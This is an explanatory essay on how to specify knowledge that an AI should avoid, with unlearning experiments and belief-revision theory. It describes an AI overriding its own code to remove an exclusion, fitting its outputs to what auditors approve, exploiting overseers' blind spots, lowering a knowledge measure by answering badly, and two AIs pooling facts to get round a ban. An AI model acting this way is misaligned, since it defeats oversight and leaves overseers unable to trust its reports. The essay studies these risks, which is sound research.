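# Specifying forbidden knowledge for an information-averse AI

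## What would it mean for an AI to be averse to some knowledge?

An information-averse AI prefers not to learn certain things, even when it could learn them without giving anything up. The idea belongs to AI safety research, where several writers have argued that some knowledge makes a powerful system more dangerous. The usual example is detailed knowledge of how human minds work, and another is knowledge of how to make a weapon. Such an AI needs a description of what to avoid, which is hard to write because facts are connected to other facts.

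Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asked how to make an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is inside your basement. This is difficult because what you keep there affects other things the AI may have to forecast, such as your electricity bill, the neighbours' complaints about noise and the deliveries to your door. If the designers simply delete the part of the AI's world model that represents the basement, the AI must still forecast these things accurately. Yudkowsky expected that many naive solutions would leave the AI with something that was not technically a model of the basement but did the same job.

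He calls the missing limit an epistemic exclusion. It stops an AI from modelling a particular part of physical or mathematical reality, or lets the AI model that part only with a restricted model class, a fixed set of models too simple to give the most accurate predictions available. If the exclusion is reflectively stable, the AI also does not want to get round it, and would leave it in place even if it could inspect and rewrite its own workings.

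Avoiding a mathematical fact is as awkward as avoiding a physical one. Yudkowsky imagined a really good mathematician that never knew or cared whether 333 is a prime number. It might have to avoid casting out nines, the old check that adds up a number's digits (3 + 3 + 3 is 9, so 9 divides 333). It would also have trouble if someone asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). The request doesn't mention primes, but working out the answer shows that 333 is 3 times 111, and so not prime.

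According to Yudkowsky, nobody had investigated how to build a reflectively stable exclusion as of December 2015. He allowed that an imperfect one might be enough for engineers. People want exclusions for practical purposes, which may be met well before the AI has zero predictive accuracy about the basement and perfect accuracy about everything else.

### Why an ordinary agent takes free information

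Decision theory gives a reason to doubt that an AI would lose interest in the basement if nobody rewarded it for looking. In the standard theory, an agent has probabilities, which are its degrees of belief about the world, and utilities, which measure how much it wants each outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

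In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that such an agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it acts. Suppose the AI looks after your house and assigns a probability of 0.2 to a flood in the basement. It can call a plumber, which has a utility of 10 if there is a flood and −5 if there isn't, or do nothing, which has a utility of 0 either way. Without looking, calling has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2, so the AI does nothing and expects 0. If it can look first, it will call only if it sees water, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. The AI would therefore give up as much as 2 units of utility to look first.

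The general proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step, has the same shape. Let Hᵢ be the hypotheses, Eₖ the possible results of the observation, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act j if Hᵢ is true. Write f(j, k) for Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ, which is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases where the observation yields Eₖ. Then

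Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The right side describes an agent that acts without looking and must choose one act for all results. The left side describes an agent that looks first and chooses an act for each result. The agent that looks can't expect to do worse, since it can always choose the act it would have chosen without looking. The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the observation shows. The agent is then indifferent between looking and not looking, so it still has no reason to give anything up to avoid looking.

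Good also applied the argument to evidence that an agent already holds, by treating a search of its own records as another observation. The argument therefore gives an AI a reason to analyze the data in its memory as well as to gather new data. Others reached versions of the theorem independently, so it isn't peculiar to Good's setup. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990), a note that Frank Ramsey left unpublished when he died in 1930, contains a proof. L. J. Savage published another in 1954, and Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

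The theorem requires that looking itself has no drawback the agent cares about, that it does not change the facts that determine whether the acts succeed, and that the agent expects to revise its probabilities in the standard way and then act on them. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions. Wheeler reports, as lore, the usual Bayesian reply that learning has a hidden drawback in every supposed exception.

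A designer can make an AI information-averse by deliberately adding a penalty for learning. The AI then maximises the expected value of U − λK, where U is the original utility, K measures how much the AI knows about the basement, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the penalty for looking in the basement is 3, the AI will decline a look worth 2. If the stakes are ten times higher, the look is worth 20 and the AI will look. Raising λ is easy enough, but K is hard to define because someone has to specify which questions count and what state of the AI counts as knowing the answer.

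If the basement door is locked, an AI with ordinary preferences still expects to gain 2 by getting past the lock. If it can rewrite itself, it has the same reason to remove a block in its own code. Yudkowsky's definition therefore requires that the AI not *want* to model the excluded thing.

### Reasons for wanting such a limit

The fullest case for excluding some knowledge from an AI concerns models of people. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their "human models" include any part of an AI that predicts human judgements or imitates human thinking, such as an accurate predictor of whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome.

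Their first worry is about checking the AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and its builders test the AI on invented data before trusting it with the real city. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about people, a design that looks good to the builders is fair evidence that it is good. If the AI also has a model of what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to what they approve of, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. Human models raise the mutual information between the AI's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, so the audit is less independent.

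Excluding human models would not remove this problem entirely. Engineers who reject every design that looks bad, and adjust the system until one looks good, are also selecting for appearance. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this outer pressure is weaker because it acts far less often than the search inside the AI.

They also worry about programming mistakes. If a bug flips the sign of an AI's goal, everyone is better off if the goal was about solving puzzles than if it was about human preferences. A faulty system with a good model of human psychology would be able to predict which errors its overseers are likely to make and which loopholes they will miss. If an AI accurately represents and cares about people's values, outsiders could also try to coerce it by threatening what those people value.

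Mind crime, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the mistreatment of beings that exist inside a computation. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and an AI could run many such models for each living human. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes mind crime more likely.

These worries do not all call for the same exclusion, so "no human models" is a convenient label for several different boundaries. Mind crime depends on the computation the AI runs, so an AI that had only memorised a psychology textbook might commit none, but it could still be rather good at manipulation. The audit problem concerns what the particular auditors like and what they fail to notice.

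A stranger proposal concerns minds very far away. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, recommends that an early AI not think about aliens at all. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence in detail has in effect built one inside itself, and it may also give in to blackmail that it has only imagined. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a subtler failure:

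1. The AI asks what causes its sense data, and considers that a distant superintelligence may be simulating a great many AIs just like it.
2. It can't tell itself apart from those copies, and there are more copies than originals, so it concludes that it is probably a copy.
3. If its goals refer to "the programmers" behind the keystrokes it receives, the simulator now decides who the programmers are and what they want.

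All the direct harm here comes from the AI's own model of the distant mind. Excluding that model also seems to sacrifice little. No known task requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences, and Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* adds that, since we have not observed any aliens, leaving them out should change little else in the AI's model of the world. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on these entries, writing that it seems futile to stop a sophisticated AI from thinking up such scenarios if humans can. Yudkowsky answered the wider objection with the example of an AI whose preferences keep it from using most of its power. A hostile model inside that AI could be dangerous despite being smaller, because it would not share those restraints.

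The plainest reason for such an aversion is to keep an AI from helping people make weapons. An AI that does not know how to make a nerve agent cannot tell a user how, however cunning the request. Some developers already try to filter hazardous material out of the training data of language models. But filtering alone would not make the AI averse to learning the recipe later, either from a document that a user supplies or by working it out. An aversion would have to cover those routes as well.

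### Reasons for letting an AI understand people

Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, debated human models with Garrabrant in February 2021. His main counterargument is that excluding human models means giving up human oversight of how the AI thinks. Overseers can reward an AI for its results alone, and in physics or engineering those results may contain little information about people. But then nobody supervises the AI's reasoning, which could be thoroughly alien. If people judge the reasoning too, their judgements reveal a lot about them, and the AI will learn this information as it learns to satisfy them. Shah expected such oversight to lower the risk by more than the extra knowledge of humans raises it. He thought a plan with this oversight was more than 100 times as likely to work as one without human models.

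He accepted part of the case, and thought an AI confined to science was less risky while it was only somewhat smarter than people. But a far more capable AI with its own goals would seek resources, so it would study the world that contains them and discover humans there, perhaps before long.

Garrabrant had by then changed his main reason for the exclusion. He argued that overseers have some hope of telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but almost none of telling an AI that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. He therefore thought it better to exclude the whole subject of people, because overseers could see whether the AI was thinking about it. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, which explains most of their disagreement.

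In a comment on the behaviourist genie, an AI that may model minds only in approved, simple ways, Christiano said he would find it shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the AI safer. He argued that if an AI stays under control only until it starts to think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble in some other way.

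Kumar and Garrabrant conceded much of the case that an AI needs human models to be useful. It is unclear how to tell a machine what you want in a complicated domain without letting it model you. Even a technical task reveals something about whoever set it, and a task such as designing a transit system also involves the needs of human passengers. They noted that an AI trained on human writing and video is much more likely to form human models than one trained in an artificial world. The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so excluding human models would go against how developers now build AI.

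On balance, Shah makes the stronger case about which plan is more likely to succeed. Garrabrant's point about the fence still holds, though, because it applies to any subject that is dangerous in some uses and harmless in others. The point depends entirely on there being a fence, which requires someone to be able to say which thoughts are about people.

### Probability, inference and ontology

A specification of what to avoid can start from a *forbidden question*, a question whose answer the AI must not learn, such as "What is in the basement?" A *forbidden category* is a set of such questions, and the AI may learn anything else.

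An AI can deduce a forbidden answer from permitted information. In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The *deductive closure* of a set of facts is everything that follows from them by given rules of inference. *Supporting facts* are permitted facts from which a forbidden one can be inferred.

More often, information only changes the probabilities of the answers. P(H | E) is the probability of H given E, and an agent that learns E, and nothing more, moves its probability for H to that value. If the AI puts the chance that your basement is flooded at 0.2, then raises it to 0.7 when it hears that every other basement in the street is flooded, it has learned a good deal about your basement without looking. *Leakage* is this change in the AI's probabilities for the answers to a forbidden question. *Residual uncertainty* is whatever remains unknown about the question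 after ideal reasoning from all the permitted information.

Deduction and probability both work on statements, and statements need a vocabulary. An AI's *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and variables it uses to represent the world. An *ontology shift* is the replacement of one ontology with another, as when physicists stopped treating heat as a fluid and began treating it as the motion of molecules.

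Each of these ideas brings a difficulty for anyone who writes the specification:

- **Inference:** permitted facts can jointly entail a forbidden one, as the factors of 333 settle whether it is prime.
- **Correlation:** permitted facts that entail nothing about a forbidden question can still make one answer to it nearly certain.
- **Changed concepts:** an AI that replaces its ontology may come to hold the forbidden knowledge in terms that the specification never mentions.

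## Which facts belong to a forbidden category, and what counts as knowing one?

Suppose you want an AI to stay ignorant of whether your basement is flooded. You could give it a list of sentences it must never come to believe. Such a list is exact, but no list can cover every way of stating a fact. If you write down "The basement is flooded", the AI can still believe that there is water all over the floor below the kitchen, or believe the same thing in Portuguese. To list only the true sentences, you also have to know the facts already, and anyone who reads the list will learn them.

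A topic label such as "the basement" covers every paraphrase of a fact about the basement, but somebody still has to decide which facts belong to the topic. It might include facts about the stairs down to the basement or the smell of damp in the hall.

A question is usually a better way to specify a forbidden category than a topic label or a list of sentences. "Is the basement flooded?" covers every sentence that answers it, in any language, and you can ask it without knowing the answer. The possible answers must be definite, though. "What's going on in the basement?" has no definite set of answers, so it is no more precise than a label.

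### Sorting possible worlds

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Relevant implication* (1988), defined exactly what a subject is, using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Taking up a subject means ignoring every difference between worlds that doesn't concern it. If the subject is the 17th century, two worlds are alike when their 17th centuries are exact duplicates, even if their 18th centuries differ. A subject therefore sorts the worlds into groups, called cells. Each world is in exactly one cell, together with all the worlds that are like it as far as the subject goes.

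A statement is wholly about the subject if its truth never varies within a cell. In other words, S is wholly about the subject when, for any two worlds w and v in the same cell,

S is true in w if and only if S is true in v.

Four worlds are enough to show how this works:

| World | Basement | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | flooded | high |
| w₂ | flooded | low |
| w₃ | dry | high |
| w₄ | dry | low |

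The question "Is the basement flooded?" has two cells, {w₁, w₂} and {w₃, w₄}. "The basement is flooded" is wholly about this question because it is true everywhere in {w₁, w₂} and false everywhere in {w₃, w₄}. So is "The basement is dry", since a statement and its denial always have the same subject. "The bill is high" is not wholly about the question, because it is true in w₁ but false in w₂, which is in the same cell.

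On this account, a subject is nearly the same thing as a question. If the subject is the number of stars, there is one cell of possible worlds for each number. Hawke (2017) points out in *Theories of Aboutness* that standard theories of questions are similar, since they identify a question with the set of its possible answers. The AI then counts as knowing the answer when all the worlds it still considers possible lie in one cell, whatever words it uses to describe them.

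The definition also shows why a ban on statements *about* the flood would be the wrong rule. "The basement is flooded and the bill is high" is true only in w₁, so its truth varies within {w₁, w₂} and it is not wholly about the flood. But an AI that learns it knows that the basement is flooded. The specification should therefore forbid the AI to find out from any statement which cell it is in.

Questions also come in finer and coarser versions. "How deep is the water?" splits the flooded cell into many smaller ones. An AI that knows the depth also knows whether there is a flood, so a ban on the coarse answer covers the fine one. The reverse doesn't hold, because an AI forbidden to know only the depth to the nearest centimetre may still learn that the water is over a metre deep. Similarly, a ban on only the complete recipe for a weapon still lets the AI learn most of the recipe.

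You could also forbid partial answers, meaning every statement that is wholly about the subject. If the subject is large, this rules out a great deal. Hawke discusses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which "Maine experiences cold winters" is about New England, because Maine is part of New England, and by the same reasoning is about the whole world. If the subject is human beings, a ban on all partial answers would stop the AI from learning that adults are usually less than three metres tall.

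### What possible worlds leave out

Lewis's account has trouble with mathematics. "2 is even" is true in every possible world, so its truth never varies within any cell, and on this account it is wholly about every subject. That includes Abraham Lincoln, which is Hawke's objection, and it includes your basement. Lewis was uneasy about this and considered adding impossible worlds, in which 2 could be odd, but that causes other problems.

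The number 333 is not prime in any possible world, so the forbidden question "Is 333 prime?" has only one non-empty cell. All the worlds that an AI considers possible are in that cell, however little arithmetic it has done. By the definition above, every AI already knows the answer, and Yudkowsky's imagined mathematician, who never finds out, could not exist. A specification that covers mathematical facts must therefore refer to something finer than worlds, such as the sentences that the AI has derived. Hawke's own theory builds subjects out of distinctions between concepts, which avoids the problem but makes the category depend on which concepts are available.

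Compound sentences cause a different problem. Lewis comes closest to giving a sentence its own subject when he splits the worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. For "The basement is flooded and the bill is high", the split is {w₁} against {w₂, w₃, w₄}. The only coarser division is the trivial one that puts all the worlds together, so Hawke objects that the sentence does not count as even *partly* about the flood. A filter that used this account to remove documents partly about the flood would let through a document that reports the flood and the bill in one sentence.

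Stephen Yablo, in *Aboutness* (2014), deals with this by asking how a sentence comes to be true or false. Its subject consists of its ways of being true and its ways of being false. In Hawke's formal version, a minimal truthmaker is a condition that guarantees the sentence is true and includes nothing unnecessary. A minimal falsemaker does the same for the sentence's being false. Write F for "the basement is flooded" and H for "the bill is high":

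- "F and H" has one minimal truthmaker, F together with H. It has two minimal falsemakers, not-F and not-H.
- "F or H" has two minimal truthmakers, F and H. It has one minimal falsemaker, not-F together with not-H.

The flood now shows up in the subject of "F and H", because a dry basement is one of the ways for that sentence to be false. The ways can also overlap, which Lewis's cells never do. "F or H" is true because of the flood in {w₁, w₂} and because of the bill in {w₁, w₃}, so in w₁ it is true in both ways. Yablo allows this overlap, as 3:AM Magazine explains, by grouping worlds by similarity, where Lewis used equivalence. Two worlds can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. w₂ resembles w₁ in being flooded and w₁ resembles w₃ in having a high bill, but w₂ and w₃ have neither in common.

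Yablo also separates what a statement contains from what merely follows from it. S contains T if S implies T and each way for T to be true follows from some way for S to be true. "F and H" contains F. F implies "F or H" but does not contain it, because "F or H" can be true because of a high bill, which the flood doesn't imply. This distinction helps whoever writes the specification, because every forbidden truth implies endless harmless "or" statements that nobody meant to exclude. Someone still has to choose the basic statements that make up the truthmakers.

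### What a label leaves undecided

People who ask for an exclusion will mostly use labels. Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge, began as a way to undo the effect of particular training examples, such as the photographs of someone who had withdrawn consent. In *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, Tan and Gong (2025) argue that regulators and business customers should be able to name the knowledge they want removed, because they cannot see the training data.

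A request for a model to unlearn something can be vague. If someone asks it to unlearn a public figure, for example, it isn't clear whether the model should also forget what that person did, the works associated with them, or their effect on society. A narrow reading of the request leaves associations that still identify the person, but widening it destroys useful knowledge of other things.

Suppose the public figure is a prime minister who signed a treaty. "When was she born?" surely belongs to the category. "What does the treaty say?" probably doesn't, and "Who signed the treaty?" could be classified either way, since it is as much about the treaty as about her. Writing out the questions forces someone to make this choice and lets others see it, though it doesn't make the choice any easier.

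Tan and Gong's own experiment avoids the problem. They imagine that a car maker, Oudi, has retired a car model and wants CLIP, a system that matches images with text, to stop recognising it. The experiment uses pictures of cars and dogs labelled at two levels. For example, CLIP should stop recognising the breed "Pointer" but still recognise a Pointer as a dog. Each dog picture has exactly one breed, so the breeds divide these pictures into separate groups, just as Lewis's cells divide the worlds. Nobody has sorted the facts about a prime minister this way, and it may be impossible. Hawke notes that some philosophers think the ordinary word "topic" is too vague or ambiguous for any single theory.

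### Signs that an AI knows something

Once the question is clear, someone has to define what state of the AI counts as knowing the answer. One test is to ask it. If the AI says that the basement is flooded, and would have said otherwise if the basement were dry, it knows. If it says nothing, it may not know, it may be refusing to answer, or you may have asked in the wrong way.

Multiple-choice questions are easier than open-ended ones and leave a model less room to refuse. They also test a weaker form of knowledge, because the right answer is supplied and the wording of some options reveals whether they are correct. But recognizing the right answer can be dangerous enough, since a would-be attacker who has narrowed a problem down to four methods needs only to be told which one works.

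Both tests depend on how the AI behaves when somebody questions it. You could look for the knowledge inside the AI instead. The obvious measure is mutual information, which for two variables X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

H is entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out a variable's value. If the basement is equally likely to be flooded or dry, its entropy is 1 bit. If one cell of the AI's memory always matches the state of the basement, the mutual information between them is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the two are unrelated, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

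In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series on what knowledge is at the level of physics, Alex Flint (2021) tested mutual information as a measure of knowledge. He imagined a computer in a shipping container that uses a camera to find an object and stores its location. If you run the search many times with the object in different places, the computer's memory will have high mutual information with the location, however the computer encodes it. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case and leaves microscopic traces, so the case could carry as much information about the object as the memory does. Flint concluded that knowledge requires information that is also accessible and useful.

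A commenter replied that other influences would make the traces on the case too noisy to reveal much. That may be so, but the measure also fails when there is no noise. Suppose the AI stores a photograph of your basement, encrypted with a published key, that it can't decrypt. The encrypted file and the published key together determine the picture exactly, so the mutual information is complete, even though the AI can't tell what the picture shows. A specification that limited mutual information would forbid the AI to store the file.

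Mutual information is too narrow a measure of knowledge in mathematics. Whether 333 is prime doesn't vary from one trial to the next, so its entropy is 0 and its mutual information with anything else is also 0. An AI that prints "333 = 3 × 111" would therefore count as ignorant of whether 333 is prime. The same problem arises for facts about how to make a given weapon, because measuring mutual information requires a range of cases or a probability distribution over them, and these facts don't vary between cases either.

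It seems better to ask what the information does. Yudkowsky worries about a structure that is not technically a model of the basement but works like one. Suppose the AI has to forecast your electricity bill and the neighbours' complaints about noise. It might form an internal variable, Q, that rises when a pump runs day and night. Nothing in the AI connects Q with the words "water" or "basement", and the AI would honestly deny knowing about a flood. But Q improves the forecasts just as a model of the basement would. An inspector could detect this by changing Q directly and checking whether the AI's forecasts and plans change as though the basement had flooded. For example, the AI might plan to order a second pump.

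Action is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. A float switch starts a pump when the water rises, but hardly anyone would say that it knows about the flood. An AI may also have knowledge that it has never had occasion to use. Flint gives the example of an object inscribed with instructions for building advanced technology. The object does nothing, but it seems to contain knowledge that an ordinary rock lacks. He states his conclusion about this criterion in the title of one post in his series, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*.

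The remaining sign is how quickly the AI relearns. If a little training brings back knowledge that an AI seemed to have lost, much of it was probably still there. Because an AI can also learn facts it never knew, its relearning speed has to be compared with the learning speed of a model that never saw the forbidden material. Suppose that model needs 1,000 training steps to reach some score. A model that has supposedly forgotten the material has kept very little if it needs 950 steps to reach the same score, but a lot if it needs only 50.

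### When the criteria disagree

These differences matter in practice because a model can do badly on one test of its knowledge and well on another. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to remove knowledge of cyberattacks from four small language models without reducing their knowledge of defensive security, which uses much of the same vocabulary.

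The method begins by running harmless questions on the subject through the model and recording the internal signals, h, that reach certain layers. It then finds the directions that account for 95% of the energy in these signals. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions, then P = I − VVᵀ is a projection that removes them. A layer with weights W normally computes Wh. The method changes this to

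(W + ΔW P)h

and trains the correction ΔW to make the model worse at predicting hazardous text. When a signal lies entirely in the protected directions, Ph = 0, so the layer's output stays exactly the same. In the last quarter of the layers, where Ronchetti applied the method, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average.

Unlearning appeared to work very well by one measure on Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with about 4 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model complied with 93 of 519 hazardous requests (17.92%). Afterward it complied with 8 (1.54%), a fall of 91.4%. It still complied with every matching harmless request.

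Ronchetti also gave the model the 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cyberattacks from WMDP, a standard test of hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy fell only from 49.32% to 48.01% after unlearning, or 26 fewer right answers. Random guessing would score 25%, so if the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of s means it knows (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the answers. By that estimate, it knew about 32% before unlearning and 31% afterwards.

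The two tests use different questions, so their results would not match perfectly even if the model withheld no answers. But the gap is far too large for that to be the main explanation. The model cannot refuse on the multiple-choice test, because the test uses only the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly makes the model refuse open-ended requests and leaves the facts in place.

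The other models support this reading. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused hazardous requests before or after unlearning, which suggests that the method strengthens a tendency to refuse where one already exists. Granite-4.2-3B was the only model that clearly lost hazardous facts, and it lost many ordinary ones too. Its score on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell from 38.40% to 28.13%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 52.37% to 32.31%.

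Ronchetti also tested Qwen3.5-4B after changing how the request was made, and after training the model further on hazardous text. The multiple-choice scores below come from the relearning test and differ slightly from those above. The closed-form edit is a version of the method that changes the weights in one calculation. The unprotected version leaves out the projection P.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Complies when asked directly | Complies after one harmless example | Multiple-choice accuracy before retraining | Steps to regain half of the lost accuracy |
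|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.92% | 37.38% | 49.37% | – |
| Trained with protection | 1.54% | 15.80% | 48.16% | not reached in 100 |
| Closed-form edit | 18.69% | 30.06% | 48.36% | not reached in 100 |
| Trained without protection | 4.24% | 0.00% | 47.26% | 30 |

Even whether a model states the answer depends on how it is asked. The model trained with protection complies about ten times as often when the hazardous request follows a single harmless question and answer on a related subject as when it is asked directly. The unprotected version's score of 0.00% is not good evidence of ignorance either. Ronchetti thinks training without protection damaged the model's ability to make sense of the harmless example.

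The relearning result in favour of the method is weaker than it looks, because the protected version had lost only 1.21 percentage points of accuracy and so had little to relearn. Regaining half of that loss would mean about 12 more right answers out of 1,987. Ronchetti acknowledges that the margin is narrow.

### Forgetting that training can undo

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, made relearning their main test. They compare a model's score E at three points: at the start, after unlearning and after a brief period of further training. If the parameters at those points are θ₀, θᵤ and θᵣ, the losses on a set of tasks T are

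Δᵤ(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θᵤ, T) and Δᵣ(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θᵣ, T).

Forgetting is reversible if Δᵣ is close to zero on the material the model was supposed to forget. It is catastrophic if Δᵤ is large both on that material and on the material the model was supposed to keep. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. Xu and colleagues found this exceptionally hard to achieve, and report one case that seems to qualify.

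One experiment trained Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, to unlearn a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy on this material was 78.9% at first. One common method trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text while keeping its behaviour on other text close to the original. This lowered the accuracy to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on how fast the training changed the model. One round of further training on the same material raised it back to about 77%.

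On its own, this recovery is weak evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, because the further training included the text it was supposed to have forgotten. Xu and colleagues also retrained models on related material that the models were meant to keep, and on unrelated text. The models recovered more slowly, but recovery after training on unrelated text is better evidence that some knowledge remained, because that text could hardly have taught them the missing facts. The ideal comparison would be with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, but training a large model that way costs too much.

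The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues found that a single round of unlearning left the models' internal representations largely intact. Small changes near the output, where the model turns its internal state into scores for the next word, can ruin its test performance while barely affecting earlier processing.

Their results also count against relying on clever questioning to test what a model knows. After repeated unlearning, some models did badly on everything. Adversarial prompts and worked examples didn't bring the knowledge back, but further training did. An auditor who could only prompt such a model would have wrongly concluded that it lacked knowledge that anyone able to retrain it could have recovered. These experiments used ordinary text and mathematics, so they don't show that hazardous knowledge would come back as easily, but the methods don't depend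 on the text being harmless.

Tan and Gong describe the general difficulty as distinguishing real erasure from surface suppression. A model may refuse to name a person but still recognise them in a picture or reveal knowledge of them through indirect reasoning.

### Question, criterion and threshold

A usable specification must first define the question and its possible answers precisely enough that two people would sort the same facts the same way. It must also state whether partial answers are forbidden. For a mathematical question, it must describe the derivations or statements the AI should not reach, because mathematical truths are the same in every possible world and so can't be distinguished by the worlds in which they hold.

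The right criterion for whether an AI knows a forbidden fact depends on the reason for the exclusion. If the aim is to prevent mind crime, the criterion is what the AI computes internally. If it is to prevent manipulation, the criterion is whether the AI acts on what it has inferred about people, however it represents those inferences. For weapons, it matters both whether the AI can state the answer and whether it can pick the answer from a set of options. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it also matters whether the model can relearn the excluded knowledge, because any user can then retrain it.

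The designers of an information-averse AI want it to prefer a low value of K, the measure of how much it knows. If they measure K by the AI's answers, the AI can lower K by answering badly. It would then be averse to revealing what it knows but could still learn freely. K therefore has to depend on the AI's internal state and how the AI uses it, and the available measures of these are the least settled.

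Finally, the specification needs a threshold, since an AI is rarely either certain or completely ignorant. The protected version of Qwen3.5-4B would meet a 5% limit on compliance with hazardous requests but exceed a 30% limit on its multiple-choice score.

No single probability threshold works for every question. Suppose the forbidden question is which of 10,000 four-digit combinations opens a safe. An AI that has narrowed them down to ten gives each a probability of 0.1. By most standards it does not know the combination, but it can open the safe in at most ten tries. If the safe locks after three wrong tries, a burglar with the AI's help still has a 30% chance of opening it. To limit that chance to one in a thousand, the specification would have to cap the AI's total probability for its three likeliest combinations at 0.001.

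## What else must be forbidden when a fact can be deduced from others?

After designers choose a forbidden question, they must also decide how to handle permitted facts that reveal the answer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented family. Suppose an AI must not know that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but it knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. If designers remove only the forbidden fact, the AI can deduce it from the other two.

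So either the father fact or the husband fact must also be forbidden. The original prohibition mentions neither, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### Why deleting one fact does nothing

Wu and colleagues write each fact as two objects and the relation between them, such as (Camila, husband, Xavier) for "Camila's husband is Xavier". A rule has the same form, with variables in place of people. The rule that gives Camila away is

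(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y),

where ∧ means "and". If X is Camila, Y is Wyatt and Z is Xavier, the two facts on the left produce the forbidden one on the right.

The deductive closure Ω(K, R) of a set of facts K under a set of rules R contains K and everything that can be derived from it by applying the rules, repeatedly if necessary. If K is just the father fact and the husband fact, the closure is those two plus (Camila, child, Wyatt). Deleting that forbidden fact from the closure leaves K, so the AI will derive the fact again the next time it applies the rule.

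This problem is worse in ordinary logic, which has many more rules. If a set of sentences is closed under ordinary logic and contains "Camila's child is Wyatt", it also contains "Camila's child is Wyatt and Sweden is in Europe", and a similar sentence for every other fact the AI knows. Each of these implies the forbidden fact, so deleting any single sentence doesn't remove the information.

The designers may also have to forbid facts from several steps earlier in a deduction. If the AI gives up the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier, it may still know the same relationship in reverse, that Xavier's child is Wyatt. *GONE* (2026), a test of whether language models have really lost a fact, includes inverse questions of this kind. It also includes chains, such as from a film to its director to the director's country.

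The AI may also be able to deduce the forbidden fact without using Xavier. Suppose Wyatt has a sister, Nora, whose mother is Camila. Under another rule, if C's mother is A and B's sister is C, then A's child is B. The AI can therefore deduce from the facts about Nora that Camila's child is Wyatt, so it has to lose something used in that deduction too.

An information-averse AI has the same problem while it is learning. Once it learns either the father fact or the husband fact, it must turn down the other. Two AIs under the same prohibition could each learn a different one of these facts, then complete the deduction by talking to each other.

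### Choosing what to give up

Philosophers and computer scientists studied this choice long before anyone tried to make a language model forget. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory in 1985 in *On the logic of theory change*. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes to legal codes, where repealing a provision achieves little if the remaining provisions still imply it.

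Gärdenfors (1992) introduces the problem in *Belief Revision* with a database of four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four must be removed, and logic alone does not determine which.

Forbidding a fact calls for contraction, the theory's term for removing a belief without adding a new one. The beliefs that are left should not imply the unwanted one, and the agent should give up no more than necessary. The natural candidates are called remainders. A remainder is a subset of the agent's beliefs that does not imply the unwanted one, but putting back any one of the missing beliefs would make the unwanted belief follow.

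Suppose the AI has three beliefs: the father fact, the husband fact, and the rule as it applies to this family. Together they imply the forbidden fact, but no two of them do. There are therefore three remainders, each missing one belief.

The AI could keep a single remainder, which loses the least but requires an arbitrary choice. It could avoid the choice by keeping only the beliefs that all the remainders share. Here they share none, so the AI would lose all three beliefs to remove one consequence.

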